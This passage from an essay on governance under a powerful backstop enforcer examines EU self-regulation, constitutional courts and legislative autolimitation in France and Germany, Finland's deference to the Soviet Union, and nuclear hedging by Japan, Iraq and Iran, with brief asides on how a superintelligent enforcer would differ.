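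Börzel and Risse have not settled how far these substitutes can replace a state. Börzel (2012) concluded in *How Much Statehood Does It Take* that effective and legitimate governance may need at least some working state, even if it is an outside one. Börzel and Risse (2021) put more weight in *Governance Under Anarchy* on fair institutions, rulers people accept as legitimate, and trust among citizens. If the later view is right, much of a society's good behavior under a backstop enforcer might come from things the enforcer did not provide.

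Börzel's 2010 paper also explains why bargaining was possible in the European cases. Since a weak state cannot threaten and a strong one has little need to share decisions, she expects cooperation to work best under a "medium" shadow of hierarchy. The Commission was in roughly that position, since it could worry an industry but needed the industry's expertise and the votes of other institutions. The PVC and paper makers could therefore bargain for self-regulation, and the hauliers and shippers could lobby the Council and Parliament. Opponents of the container could also defy the Commission, because it could not carry out its threat alone. An enforcer that nobody can resist would not need anyone's votes, and a superintelligent one might not need the firms' expertise either.

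## Legislatures under constitutional courts

The European Commission could threaten the PVC makers only with a law that other institutions would have had to approve. A constitutional court can strike down a law on its own authority. It also resembles a narrow backstop enforcer in that it acts only when asked, compares laws with a constitution and publishes its reasons. But it has no army, so it relies on the politicians it has overruled to carry out its decisions.

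Political scientists call it autolimitation when lawmakers cut back their own bills because they expect a court to review them. Landfried (1985), in *The Impact of the German Federal Constitutional Court on Politics*, wrote that West Germany's founders had created the most powerful constitutional court in the world after the Nazi regime. The court acted only on request, but it played an active part in shaping policy. Engst, in *From Guardian to Policy Maker*, cites Landfried for the view that autolimitation is among the main powers of Europe's constitutional courts, but describes that view as speculation.

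Most of these courts follow a design by the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, as Alec Stone Sweet (2003) explains in *Why Europe Rejected American Judicial Review*. Kelsen saw the court as a "negative legislator", which could strike down laws but not write them. He wanted constitutions to leave out rights such as equality and liberty because he thought judges who applied such open-ended terms would end up making law. European constitutions included rights anyway after the Second World War. As a result, the courts have narrow procedures, but many of the limits they enforce are standards rather than bright-line rules.

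### The French Constitutional Council

The French constitution of 1958 created the Constitutional Council to keep parliament from encroaching on the executive. According to Stone Sweet's *Judicialization and the Construction of Governance*, the Council had made only six decisions by 1970 and sided with the prime minister each time. In 1971 it struck down a government-backed law for violating constitutional rights, although the constitution's drafters had refused to give it a bill of rights to enforce. A constitutional amendment in 1974 allowed any 60 deputies or senators to refer a law to the Council. It reviews laws after parliament passes them but before they take effect, and it has 30 days to decide.

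Opposition parties soon referred almost every major law. After 1981 they referred about 30 percent of all legislation, and 57 percent of referrals led to an annulment.

France's Constitutional Council vetoed the left-wing government's nationalization bill in January 1982 because it would have paid shareholders too little, and specified how the state should compensate them. The government complained that the Council was usurping its authority, but it wrote the Council's formula into a new bill. Opposition deputies also referred the new bill to the Council, which approved it in February. The nationalizations cost 25 percent more than the government had planned.

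Lawmakers changed many more bills before the Council reviewed them. Oppositions learned to threaten to refer bills to the Council unless the majority accepted their amendments, a tactic Stone Sweet calls "constitutional blackmail". During the 1980s, parliament adopted hundreds of amendments after debates that began with such threats, and rewrote dozens of important bills. Governments had their legal advisers check every draft, and the parties recruited young law professors to argue about the constitution in parliamentary debates. An earlier study, *In the shadow of the Constitutional Council* (1989), describes the French parliament as gradually coming under the Council's tutelage.

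### When a majority trims a bill

In *Abstract judicial review, legislative bargaining, and policy compromise*, the political scientist Georg Vanberg (1998) used game theory to study what happens when a parliamentary minority can challenge a law in court. He concluded that the court's most important effects come before it rules, and that majorities propose more moderate bills than they would without the court.

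The majority has to consider the chance *r* that the opposition will challenge the bill, the chance *v* that the court will then veto it, the value *b* of the policy, and the cost *c* of losing. Losing costs parliamentary time, because the majority has to pass a new law. It is also embarrassing, since voters expect politicians to play by the rules. In a simplified version of the calculation, the full bill is worth

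b − rv(b + c),

because with probability *rv* the majority loses the policy and pays the cost of defeat as well. It will trim the bill if a version that the court would certainly accept is worth more than this.

Suppose the majority gains 100 if its bill survives and loses 150 if the court vetoes it. The opposition is 80 percent likely to challenge the bill, and the court would veto it in a quarter of challenges. The bill then has a 20 percent chance of failing and an expected value of 50. If a safe version is worth 55, the majority will choose it and give up 45 of the policy's full value. But if the court reviewed the full bill, it would uphold it three times out of four, so the majority usually overcomplies. It does so because of the potential loss of 150. If a veto meant only going without the policy, the full bill would be worth 80 and the majority would keep it.

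The same figures help explain why blackmail worked in France. An opposition that can credibly promise not to refer the bill can demand amendments that leave the majority almost 50 worse off, even if the amendments have nothing to do with the constitution.

A court cannot easily correct this kind of caution, because it never reviews the clause that lawmakers removed. West Germany's law on codetermination, the representation of employees on company boards, is an example. In 1974 the government proposed giving employees and shareholders equal numbers of seats on the supervisory boards of large companies. Legal scholars warned parliament that full parity might violate shareholders' property rights. The 1976 law kept the equal numbers but gave the chair a second vote to break ties, and it let shareholders choose the chair if the two sides disagreed. The smaller party in the governing coalition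 also wanted a weaker law, so fear of the court was not the only reason for the change.

Employers challenged the law anyway. The constitutional court upheld it, noting that it fell short of parity (Bundesverfassungsgericht 1979). The judges declined to decide whether other forms of codetermination would be constitutional, so supporters of parity did not learn whether their concession had been necessary.

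In *Judging Socialist Reform* (1994), Stone Sweet compared German reforms from 1969 to 1976 with French ones from 1981 to 1985. He concluded that constitutional courts encourage some legislative solutions and undermine others, and that governments and members of parliament often begin to behave like judges.

### Lawmakers who take the risk

Some majorities pass laws despite warnings that the court will strike them down. In December 2008 the German parliament allowed federal police to monitor suspects' online activities covertly. The constitutional court had struck down a state law with virtually the same provisions only months earlier, and constitutional lawyers had told parliament that the court would strike down the new act too (Schroeder 2022, *Pushing Boundaries*). One senior lawmaker told Schroeder in an interview that a politician who refuses to take risks has little room to make policy.

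*Signalling non-compliance threats*, a manuscript version of the study, reports that in April 2016 the court found several of the act's provisions unconstitutional and instructed parliament to legislate again. Some legal scholars thought the rewritten act complied with the ruling in name only.

By then the police had held their new powers for seven years. The French Council reviews a law before it takes effect, but a German law may operate for years before the court rules on it, which makes it more attractive to risk passing a law the court may strike down. If the majority in the earlier example could enjoy half the policy's value before losing it, the full bill would be worth 60 instead of 50, and the majority would no longer prefer the safe version, worth 55.

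Schroeder suggests that lawmakers might also take the risk because defying a warning may make the court more lenient. In his model, some lawmakers would obey an unfavorable ruling, while others value the policy enough to evade it, and the court does not know which kind it faces. The court suffers a loss *a* if an unconstitutional law stays in force, and a further loss *k* to its authority if lawmakers evade its ruling. If *p* is the chance that they would evade it, the court's expected loss is p(a + k) from striking down an unconstitutional law and *a* from upholding it. The court therefore upholds every law when *p* is greater than a/(a + k).

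In an established democracy *p* is usually lower than that, and the outcome depends on how doubtful the law looks. Schroeder assumes that the court will review the law and that the alternative is no law. Obedient lawmakers then pass it as long as the probability that it is unconstitutional is below b/(b + c), or 40 percent with the earlier figures. Above that level they sometimes drop the law, but defiant lawmakers always pass it, so passing a very doubtful law is some evidence of defiance.

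If the court struck down every unconstitutional law of this kind, all the obedient lawmakers would back down, leaving only the defiant ones, whom the court would rather not confront. If it struck down none, nobody would back down. The court therefore strikes down just enough of these laws to leave obedient lawmakers undecided, which keeps lawmakers' overall chance of losing at 40 percent. For example, if lawyers put the chance that a law is unconstitutional at 80 percent, the court strikes it down in only half of the cases where it finds a violation. Past the threshold, a more blatant violation doesn't increase lawmakers' risk of defeat.

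To test this, Schroeder collected 417 provisions, from 275 German federal laws adopted between 1977 and 2015, that were later challenged in the constitutional court. The court struck down 213 of them, or 51 percent. He then searched the final parliamentary debates for members who had called a provision unconstitutional. Opposition members had objected to 102 provisions and members of the governing coalition to 34. He treats the coalition's objections as more credible warnings, because politicians rarely accuse their own allies of violating the constitution.

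The court was about 10 percentage points more likely to strike down a provision if only the opposition had objected than if nobody had. If coalition members had also objected, it was about 21 points less likely to do so than if only the opposition had. The second result is surprising if the coalition's critics were right about the constitution, but it fits the idea that the court holds back when a majority has shown that it will not be deterred.

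The second result is fragile because it rests on the 34 provisions, and the estimate from one of Schroeder's two main models is consistent with no effect. Some of the critics may also have been wrong or speaking for their constituents. In the early 1990s, for instance, more than 100 coalition members objected to limits on reclaiming expropriated property in eastern Germany, but the court upheld them. The surveillance act does not fit the theory neatly either, because the court struck down parts of it. However, Schroeder finds tentative signs that the effect of a majority's defiance fades with time.

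Lawmakers may even pass a law because they expect a court to strike it down. Fox and Stephenson (2011), in *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing*, show that a court can encourage leaders to enact bold but unwise policies by saving them from the consequences, although it can also discourage them by alerting voters to unjustified laws. Ward and Gabel, in *Judicial Review Timing and Legislative Posturing*, extend the model to courts that review laws before they take effect. Such review creates an opportunity for moral hazard, because a majority can take credit for a popular bill and leave the court to stop it before it does any harm.

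### How much freedom the lawmakers kept

The three tests of substantive autonomy (distance, contestability and spread) give different results here. On distance, French lawmakers evidently did not generally stay well within constitutional limits, or the Council would have found less to annul in the many laws that oppositions sent to it. But codetermination suggests that lawmakers can retreat far from a limit on a particular issue when they are unsure where it is.

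Legislative majorities could usually bear a defeat in court. A court can remove the offending clauses and leave the rest of the law in force, or it can save a doubtful law by interpreting it narrowly. Stone Sweet reports that the French call the removal of clauses amputation. Like a railroad that pays only for its excess harm, a majority that loses only the parts of a law that go too far has little reason to stay far from the boundary. It can also try again, as the French government did within weeks.

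Contestability was high because the courts explained their decisions. The French Council's decisions grew from an average of 7 paragraphs in the late 1970s to 23 in the first half of the 1980s, and the Council began to answer the parties' arguments point by point. Lawyers could use its past rulings to estimate the risk of a veto, and a government that lost knew what to change. Schroeder limits his theory to courts with plenty of precedent, since lawmakers cannot judge their chances if rulings are unpredictable.

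Yet each explanation also created new rules. Once the Council had said how to compensate shareholders, the government could no longer choose its own formula. In more than 20 decisions on criminal law, the Council vetoed dozens of changes and set precise rules for future ones. Oppositions enforced those rules by threatening to refer any bill that ignored them to the Council. Lawmakers became more certain about which laws the Council would allow, but had fewer options to choose from.

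Spread is harder to judge because the mandate grew. In 1958 the Council's job was to police the division of power between parliament and the executive. By the 1980s it could review almost any law for its effect on rights, largely because of its own decision in 1971. Stone Sweet expects this kind of growth wherever people regularly bring disputes to a judge who gives reasons, since every ruling supplies material for the next dispute. In the French case, a narrow initial mandate and published reasons did not stop the enforcer from expanding its role.

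Politicians did have some power over the courts. French parties of both left and right threatened to abolish the Council when in government, though they relied on it in opposition. Vanberg's work, cited by Schroeder, suggests that Germany's constitutional court holds back when the public is unlikely to notice politicians ignoring a ruling. This part of the lawmakers' freedom came from the court's need for their compliance. For an enforcer that needs nobody's compliance, *p* in Schroeder's model would be zero, and passing a doubtful law would no longer signal defiance. The court then strikes down every violation it finds, and lawmakers drop any bill whose risk exceeds 40 percent.

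## Finland beside the Soviet Union, 1944 to 1991

After the Second World War, Finnish governments had to guess what would displease the Soviet Union, whereas French and German lawmakers could read a court's reasons before they drafted the next bill. The Soviet Union could also do far more harm than a court could by striking down a law. Finland remained a democracy throughout, but its politicians, publishers and broadcasters often did what they thought the Soviet leadership wanted. Critics abroad called this Finlandization.

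### What Finland kept and what it signed

Finland fought the Soviet Union from 1939 to 1940, after a Soviet invasion, and again from 1941 to 1944 with German help. It lost both wars but kept its independence. *Why Finlandization Is a Terrible Model For Ukraine* (Antti Ruokonen, 2022) describes the harsh settlement. Finland gave up territory, resettled about 420,000 people, more than a tenth of its population, and tried its wartime leaders under a law written for the purpose. It also leased the Soviet Union a military base whose guns could reach Helsinki, which the Soviets returned in 1956. Finland kept contested elections, its own courts, a market economy and an army under its own command.

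In February 1948, Stalin's *Letter to the State President of Finland, Paasikivi* proposed a treaty, citing those that Hungary and Romania had just signed. President Juho Kusti Paasikivi stalled and consulted the parties in parliament. According to *YYA and the fear of a coup in spring 1948*, a history on jkpaasikivi.fi, he had already said that Finland would not condone an attack on the Soviet Union through its territory, but he wanted any agreement to apply only to Finnish territory.

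He largely succeeded. The Treaty of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance obliged Finland to fight if Germany or a German ally attacked Finland, or attacked the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. Soviet forces would help if necessary, and the two governments would confer if such an attack threatened. Finland also promised not to join any alliance against the Soviet Union, and each side promised to stay out of the other's internal affairs. The preamble acknowledged Finland's wish to remain outside conflicts between the great powers.

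Kansikas (2017), in *Dismantling the Soviet Security System*, points out that consultations were not automatic, because both governments had to agree that they were necessary. But Finns generally saw letting the Red Army in as a possible first step toward annexation, so their leaders tried to avoid giving any reason for talks. *Neutrality as Identity* (Aunesluoma and Rainio-Niemi, 2016) attributes the Finnish habit of anticipating Soviet reactions to this fear. Like the railroad under a severe fixed sanction, Finnish leaders had reason to assume the strictest limit, since even a small misjudgment might end the country's independence.

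### The Night Frost

In the election of July 1958, a Communist-led alliance won about a quarter of the vote and became the largest group in parliament, but the other parties kept it out of government. The Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm formed a five-party coalition that included conservatives. Soviet officials distrusted eight of its 15 ministers.

They showed their displeasure mostly through delays. That autumn, a *Telegram From the Embassy in Finland to the Department of State*, later published by the US State Department, reported that Soviet officials had stopped issuing visas to Finns and had not answered Finland's requests for talks on trade and a promised loan. The Soviet ambassador had also left without a formal farewell, and the Finnish government learned from a press announcement that he wasn't coming back. According to Ruokonen, the KGB also told President Urho Kekkonen directly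 that the government had to change.

Kekkonen, who had succeeded Paasikivi in 1956, came from the Agrarian Party and had never supported the coalition. The Agrarian ministers walked out, and Fagerholm resigned on December 4. The party's stated reason, according to an editorial note by the US State Department, was that his government could no longer maintain good relations with the Soviet Union. Kekkonen then tried and failed 11 times to form a coalition, according to another of the department's notes, before he appointed an Agrarian minority government in January 1959. A new Soviet ambassador arrived and talks resumed. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told Kekkonen that he did not trust the new government but did trust him personally.

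The American embassy's *Despatch From the Embassy in Finland to the Department of State* (1959) blamed the fall of the government on domestic rivalry, "aided and abetted by willing Soviet leaders". The embassy was hardly neutral, since Western governments had warned the Finns not to let the Communists into office. Finland was also unusually vulnerable that winter. *Finland's Troubles*, a December 1958 newspaper comment in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, argued that a country with a sounder economy and political structure could have disregarded the pressure. But *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Holmila and Ahonen, 2022) notes that Paasikivi had defended a Social Democratic government from 1949 to 1951 despite constant Soviet criticism, so a president who wanted to keep Fagerholm in office might at least have tried to do the same.

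### The Note Crisis

On October 30, 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, handed Finland's ambassador a note proposing consultations under the treaty. The note cited a threat from West Germany and its allies. Finnish governments had spent 13 years trying to avoid such a request. Kekkonen also faced a presidential election in which several parties had united behind a rival, Olavi Honka.

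Finland's foreign minister met Gromyko and learned that the Soviet Union wanted assurances that Finland's political course would not change. Kekkonen dissolved parliament and called early elections, and the alliance behind Honka began to break up. Kekkonen then traveled to Novosibirsk, where Khrushchev agreed on November 24 to postpone the consultations but kept the option of returning to them. Honka withdrew from the presidential race the same day. In the joint communiqué, according to Finland 100's *Important dates*, Kekkonen accepted the Soviet view of the danger and Khrushchev expressed confidence in Finland's ability to manage its own neutrality.

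Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders wanted consultations. Hannu Rautkallio, a critic of Kekkonen, has argued that the president asked for the note himself to strengthen his grip on power, while Kekkonen's biographer Juhani Suomi defends him. Either way, Finns had watched one politician end a Soviet threat, and he remained president for another two decades.

### Speaking for Moscow

The constitution put the president in charge of foreign relations and let him nominate governments. Kekkonen could therefore act on his own interpretation of Soviet wishes, as David Arter explains in *From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation to the end of Finlandisation* (2022). In the 1970s three parties, including the conservative National Coalition, stayed out of government for what politicians called "general reasons", which everyone understood to mean that Moscow or Kekkonen would not accept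 them.

The National Coalition remained in opposition even after its best election result up to then, in 1979. Yet one of the two leading figures at the Soviet embassy would apparently have accepted the party in government, while the other was probably behind an article attacking it in *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Even a Finn who wanted to do what Moscow wanted would have had to choose which official to believe.

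In 1973 parliament set the constitution aside to give Kekkonen four more years without an election. According to Arter, Soviet leaders had said they would accept Finland's trade agreement with the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, only if he stayed in office. Supporters of the extension portrayed its opponents as the extreme right. Yuri Deryabin, a Soviet diplomat, wrote in his memoirs that Moscow sorted Finnish leaders into friends and enemies, and that the leaders, including Kekkonen, knew this and took advantage of it. Before the 1982 presidential election, the chairman of the Center Party talked with Soviet officials about trade deals that would have helped his party's candidate. Parliament's constitutional committee later rejected charges of treason. All the major parties had sought similar help, so a prosecution would have set an awkward precedent.

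A Finnish party excluded for "general reasons" had no way to find out whether Moscow objected, and the men who claimed to know were often the party's competitors. French opposition parties used the Constitutional Council against their rivals in much the same way, but a French majority could ignore their threats and get a ruling.

### Books, films and school lessons

Some Finnish censorship began with formal demands. Article 8 of the 1947 peace treaty, reprinted in a newspaper in Papers Past, confirmed that Finland had to suppress organizations spreading propaganda hostile to the Soviet Union. Libraries had already removed more than 20,000 books from their shelves in the autumn of 1944, on the government's instructions. In 1948 parliament made publicly denigrating a foreign state a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

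Ruokonen found only two uses of that law before parliament repealed it in 1995. In one, a court fined two editors whose magazine had suggested that Stalin's persecution caused the death of Andrei Zhdanov, who had headed the Allied commission supervising Finland after the war. The small number of prosecutions might mean that editors wrote freely, or that they had learned what to leave out. Events in publishing and broadcasting make the second explanation more likely.

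In 1963 the Finnish publisher Tammi released Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's labor camp novel *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich*, with a barbed-wire letter on the cover. Finnish authorities banned the film of the novel in 1972, and the national broadcaster briefly switched off a transmitter in the Åland Islands so that viewers there could not watch it on Swedish television. But in 1974 Tammi turned down Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, about the Soviet labor camps, on the advice of Prime Minister Kalevi Sorsa. The Finnish translation came out in Stockholm instead.

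Schoolbooks changed too. The novelist Sofi Oksanen recalls in *A lion in a cage* (2015) that Finnish children learned that Soviet farmers had joined collective farms voluntarily and that the Baltic states had simply become new Soviet republics. Kekkonen suggested in 1973 that Finland could have avoided the 1939 war by signing a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1938. Because Holmila and Ahonen see no clear Soviet pressure behind this rewriting of history, they attribute it mainly to Finns pursuing their own political advantage.

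Arter borrows the historian Esko Salminen's distinction between passive self-censorship, which came from a real fear of harming relations with the Soviet Union or provoking reprisals, and active self-censorship, which was a tactic for getting ahead. The two are hard to separate in any single decision. A publisher who rejected Solzhenitsyn could have been worried about the country, his firm or his friends in government, but whatever his motive, he would probably have said he was worried about the country.

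The publication of Paasikivi's diaries in 1985 offers a rare test of how much Finns could have printed. The diaries showed that Paasikivi, the architect of friendly relations with the Soviet Union, had been bitterly opposed to it. President Mauno Koivisto, Kekkonen's successor, and the Soviet ambassador both tried to stop the book. It came out anyway, Soviet officials protested, and nothing further happened. The politicians had evidently overestimated the danger, though the result might have been different in 1975, a decade before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

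### An insult and two judgments

The word "Finlandization" came from other countries' worries. In the 1950s Austria's foreign minister, Karl Gruber, cited Finland as a neutral country in a worse position than his own. The German political scientist Richard Löwenthal later popularized the idea. Sariola, in *Finland and Finlandization*, dates Löwenthal's use of the word to 1961, while Ruokonen puts it in the late 1960s. West German conservatives then used it against Chancellor Willy Brandt, whose Ostpolitik sought better relations with the communist East. They warned that West Germany might end up like Finland.

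Many Finns resented being used as a warning, especially as they had fought two wars to stay out of the Soviet bloc. Kekkonen tried to reclaim the word "Finlandization" in 1977, saying that it meant political compromise with the Soviet Union and that Finns were satisfied with the results. In 2022, after President Emmanuel Macron of France reportedly suggested Finlandization for Ukraine, a former Finnish prime minister replied that people in Finnish foreign policy considered the term offensive.

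Defenders of the policy argue that Finland had no better choice. Western armies would not have come to its aid in a major war, and official protests would have done nothing for the Hungarians in 1956 or the Czechoslovaks in 1968. By giving way on words and gestures, Finland kept its democracy and its access to Western markets. The historian John Lukacs called Finland "vindicated" in 1992. People in Soviet-controlled Eastern Europe had aspired to its position.

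Critics look at what happened inside Finland. The Finnish diplomat Max Jakobson thought the danger in the 1970s came from "internal submission, compliance and surrender". Arter, citing Pesu and Forsberg's *The Finlandization of Finland*, describes an insidious political culture that permeated all of society. Tauno Tiusanen, an economist who described the dismal state of the Soviet economy, felt it best to leave Finland.

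Holmila and Ahonen accept much of both judgments, considering Finlandization a stabilizing foreign policy and a disaster in domestic politics. They argue that Finns rarely tested Soviet limits, even though the Soviets retreated when tested. But Finns probably resisted where they expected to succeed, which weakens the argument. When Kekkonen pressed for Finland to join a Nordic economic union in 1970, Moscow ruled it out. Soviet sources from the Brezhnev years remain closed, so nobody can say how many other refusals would have gone unpunished.

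### Where Finland was free

Finland held out most firmly on defense, the treaty's central subject. Soviet leaders repeatedly sought joint military exercises between 1954 and 1978, and the Finns always declined. Lauri Sutela, who commanded the armed forces in the 1970s, sometimes kept information from President Kekkonen in case he gave way. Finland had less freedom in diplomacy. It refused American aid under the Marshall Plan in 1947 and stayed officially silent about the invasions of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. But it hosted arms control talks between the superpowers and the 1975 summit on European security.

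Finland usually got what it needed in trade, but late or in return for concessions. In 1972, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev invoked the 1948 treaty when he asked Kekkonen to delay the EEC agreement, although the treaty concerned a German attack. Finland signed in 1973, after agreeing to a similar arrangement with the Soviet bloc's economic organization. Both sides knew the Soviet-bloc arrangement mattered little, and Holmila and Ahonen suspect that Finland could have skipped it without much trouble. Brezhnev's personal interest makes that less certain than they suggest.

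Finland's economy remained capitalist, and the country built a welfare state like those of its Nordic neighbors. Occasionally the government overruled a company for the sake of Soviet relations. For example, the power company IVO wanted a West German or American nuclear reactor, but the government made it buy two Soviet ones as part of a wider trade deal. Finnish engineers added their own safety and automation technology, and the next two reactors came from Sweden.

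Finns had the most freedom in private. They watched Western films and dreamed of Western holidays. Laila Hirvisaari's historical novels about people evacuated from Karelia, which Finland had lost to the Soviet Union, sold more than four million copies in a country of about five million people. Public speech and the choice of governments suffered most, even though the Soviet Union had promised in the treaty not to interfere in Finland's internal affairs. The Finnish case is therefore a bad one by the test of spread, because the written limits were narrow and people deferred most on matters outside them.

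### After the threat

The Soviet Union began to loosen its control over Finland before Finnish leaders gave up their own restraint. On a visit to Helsinki in October 1989, Gorbachev recognized Finland's neutrality without reservations and indicated that Soviet political control over its foreign policy would end. In September 1990 Finland unilaterally reinterpreted the treaty, and the Kremlin did not object. Yet in January 1991 Koivisto called the Baltic states' bid for independence an internal Soviet matter. Days later Soviet forces killed 14 people in Lithuania, and he kept to this position while demonstrators in Helsinki demanded his resignation. Finland and Russia ended the treaty in January 1992, a few weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved.

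Finland joined the European Union in 1995 but stayed out of NATO. In 1996, 70 percent of Finns opposed NATO membership, and support never rose above 28 percent in a series of polls between 1998 and 2021. Either the Cold War policy had been closer to what many Finns wanted than its critics assumed, or decades of caution had shaped what they wanted. Aunesluoma and Rainio-Niemi lean toward the first explanation, arguing that neutrality came to be seen as a mere tool only after the Cold War. Arter emphasizes the habit of caution, reporting that Finland's foreign policy institute left a study of Russia's 2014 attack on Ukraine unpublished because its authors refused to remove the word "invasion".

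At the end of 2021, Russia announced that Finland and Sweden must not join NATO. President Sauli Niinistö later said that Finland had stayed out by its own choice and that the announcement denied it that choice. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed public opinion far more. Within four days a majority of Finns favored membership for the first time, and by May support had reached 76 percent. Parliament backed the application by 188 votes to 8, and Finland joined in April 2023.

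## States that stop just short of nuclear weapons

Finnish leaders tended to keep well away from anything that might anger Moscow. Several governments with nuclear programs have instead come close to building a bomb, expecting that nobody would attack them if they stopped short. They answer to several authorities rather than one: a treaty, a UN agency that can inspect but not punish, and a few powerful states that occasionally bomb nuclear sites.

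### The room the treaty leaves

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, in force since 1970, accepts five nuclear-armed states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Its other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material serves peaceful purposes. Article IV protects their "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy peacefully, as long as they keep their promise about weapons.

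A country can come close to a bomb while keeping its promise not to build one and using its right to peaceful nuclear energy, because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, only about seven are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share by removing other uranium atoms. If no uranium-235 is lost, reaching 4 percent, which is typical of reactor fuel, means removing about 825 atoms and keeping 175. At 20 percent, 35 atoms remain; at 60 percent, 12; and at 90 percent, the usual level for weapons, 8. A country that makes reactor fuel has therefore already removed most of the unwanted atoms, and one with 60 percent uranium has removed nearly all of them.

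The treaty doesn't limit enrichment levels or stocks, and it doesn't define what counts as manufacturing a weapon. A member can therefore lawfully come within weeks of having enough material for a bomb, as long as it declares the material, shows it to inspectors and has a peaceful purpose for it.

A government that deliberately keeps the option of a bomb open is hedging. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), the first comprehensive study of the idea, Ariel Levite examined why the dozens of nuclear powers predicted in the 1960s never appeared. He gave most of the credit to American policy, but he also found that some countries had settled for keeping, or seeming to keep, "a viable option for the relatively rapid acquisition of nuclear weapons". The time they would need ranged from several weeks to a few years. In *Living with nuclear hedging*, Bowen and Moran (2015) add that having advanced technology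 doesn't prove that a country is hedging, since it may want the technology for innocent reasons. There must also be signs that the country wants the weapons option.

Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, identifies four routes to a bomb: hedging, sprinting for it openly, hiding the program, and developing it under a major power's protection. In a later book he divided hedgers into three groups. Argentina and Brazil are "technical hedgers", which already have some of what a bomb requires, while Japan and Germany hedge as insurance against losing American protection, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. "Hard hedgers" are closest to the decision to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association's review of the book, *Seeking the Bomb*, describes their attitude to nuclear weapons as "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never". Narang places Iran in this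 group, according to PIR Center's *Seeking the bomb or a bomb option*.

A hedger can gain influence without having a nuclear weapon. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and that the choice depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways such a threat can deter an attacker. An attack may prompt the country to arm, a long war may give it time to finish a weapon and use it, and the attacker can't be sure the country doesn't already have one. Fuhrmann thinks this can make a country safer, though it can also provoke an attack.

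### Japan and Iraq

Japan enriches uranium and owns many tonnes of plutonium, the other material used in bombs, much of it stored in Britain and France. The United States and Israel have both bombed Iran's plants but leave Japan's alone. Bowen and Moran treat programs that exceed civil needs, concealment and military involvement as signs of hedging. Japan shows the first sign, since its plutonium has long exceeded what its reactors could use. But it is open with inspectors and relies on American protection, and the United States presumably trusts its intentions. Other governments can copy Japan's technology, but few can get a similar alliance, so they can learn little from its example about how close to a weapon they may safely go.

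Iraq had no such protection. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and the reactor was subject to IAEA inspection. Advocates of preventive strikes have often credited the raid with keeping Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb before the Gulf War of 1991.

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to reach a different conclusion. The Iraqis did not yet have a weapons program, and had meant the reactor to give them know-how they could use if they later got a more suitable one. The attack led them to start a weapons program in secret and forced them to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder than making plutonium in a reactor. The program was grossly inefficient, but by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons, and it took a war to stop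 the program.

The strike therefore slowed the technical work but made Iraq's leaders more determined. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter likewise doubts that it delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was poorly equipped to produce plutonium. Nobody can show what Saddam would have done without the raid. He was at war with Iran and might have ordered a weapons program anyway. But after 1981 the important work was hidden from inspectors, which made it harder to know when Iraq was near the boundary.

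### Iran and its several red lines

The Washington Institute, an American think tank, distinguishes "sneak-out", making weapons material at a secret site, from "creep-out", slowly building up stocks at sites that inspectors can visit. Iran tried sneak-out between 1999 and 2003, and perhaps until 2009. The world learned of its undeclared facilities at Natanz and Arak in 2002. Afterwards Iran turned increasingly to creep-out. By April 2015 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, far more than it needed, since Russia supplied the fuel for its only power reactor.

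Bowen and Moran argue that hedging suited Iran's domestic politics as well as its security. Politicians of all factions treated enrichment as a national right, but they did not agree on building a weapon, and proof of a military program would have exposed the regime to attack.

The states that might attack Iran disagreed about what limit to set on its nuclear program. In 2012 President Barack Obama promised to stop Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon. That September, at the United Nations, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line across a picture of a bomb. The line marked the point where Iran would have enough medium-enriched uranium to make a bomb after further enrichment. Bowen and Moran note that Iran carefully kept its stockpile below the Israeli limit until it reached an interim agreement with the major powers in November 2013. During that period, at least, Iran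 went nearly as far as a clear limit allowed, much as Calfee and Craswell's model predicts.

A fuller agreement in 2015 capped enrichment at 3.67 percent. After the United States abandoned it in 2018, Iran gradually broke its limits, and in 2021 it began enriching to 60 percent, well past Netanyahu's line. The response at first was sanctions, along with sabotage that most observers attributed to Israel.

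In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that American agencies did not believe Iran was building a weapon. Two months later the American negotiator, Steve Witkoff, said the red line was enrichment itself and ruled out even a 1 percent capability. Iran had therefore crossed Witkoff's line but not Obama's. Israel, which said Iran was close to a bomb, attacked on June 13, two days before talks were due to resume, and the United States joined the attack on June 22.

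The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared that year and inspectors had never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The war that the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026, brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By mid-November Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in 2025.

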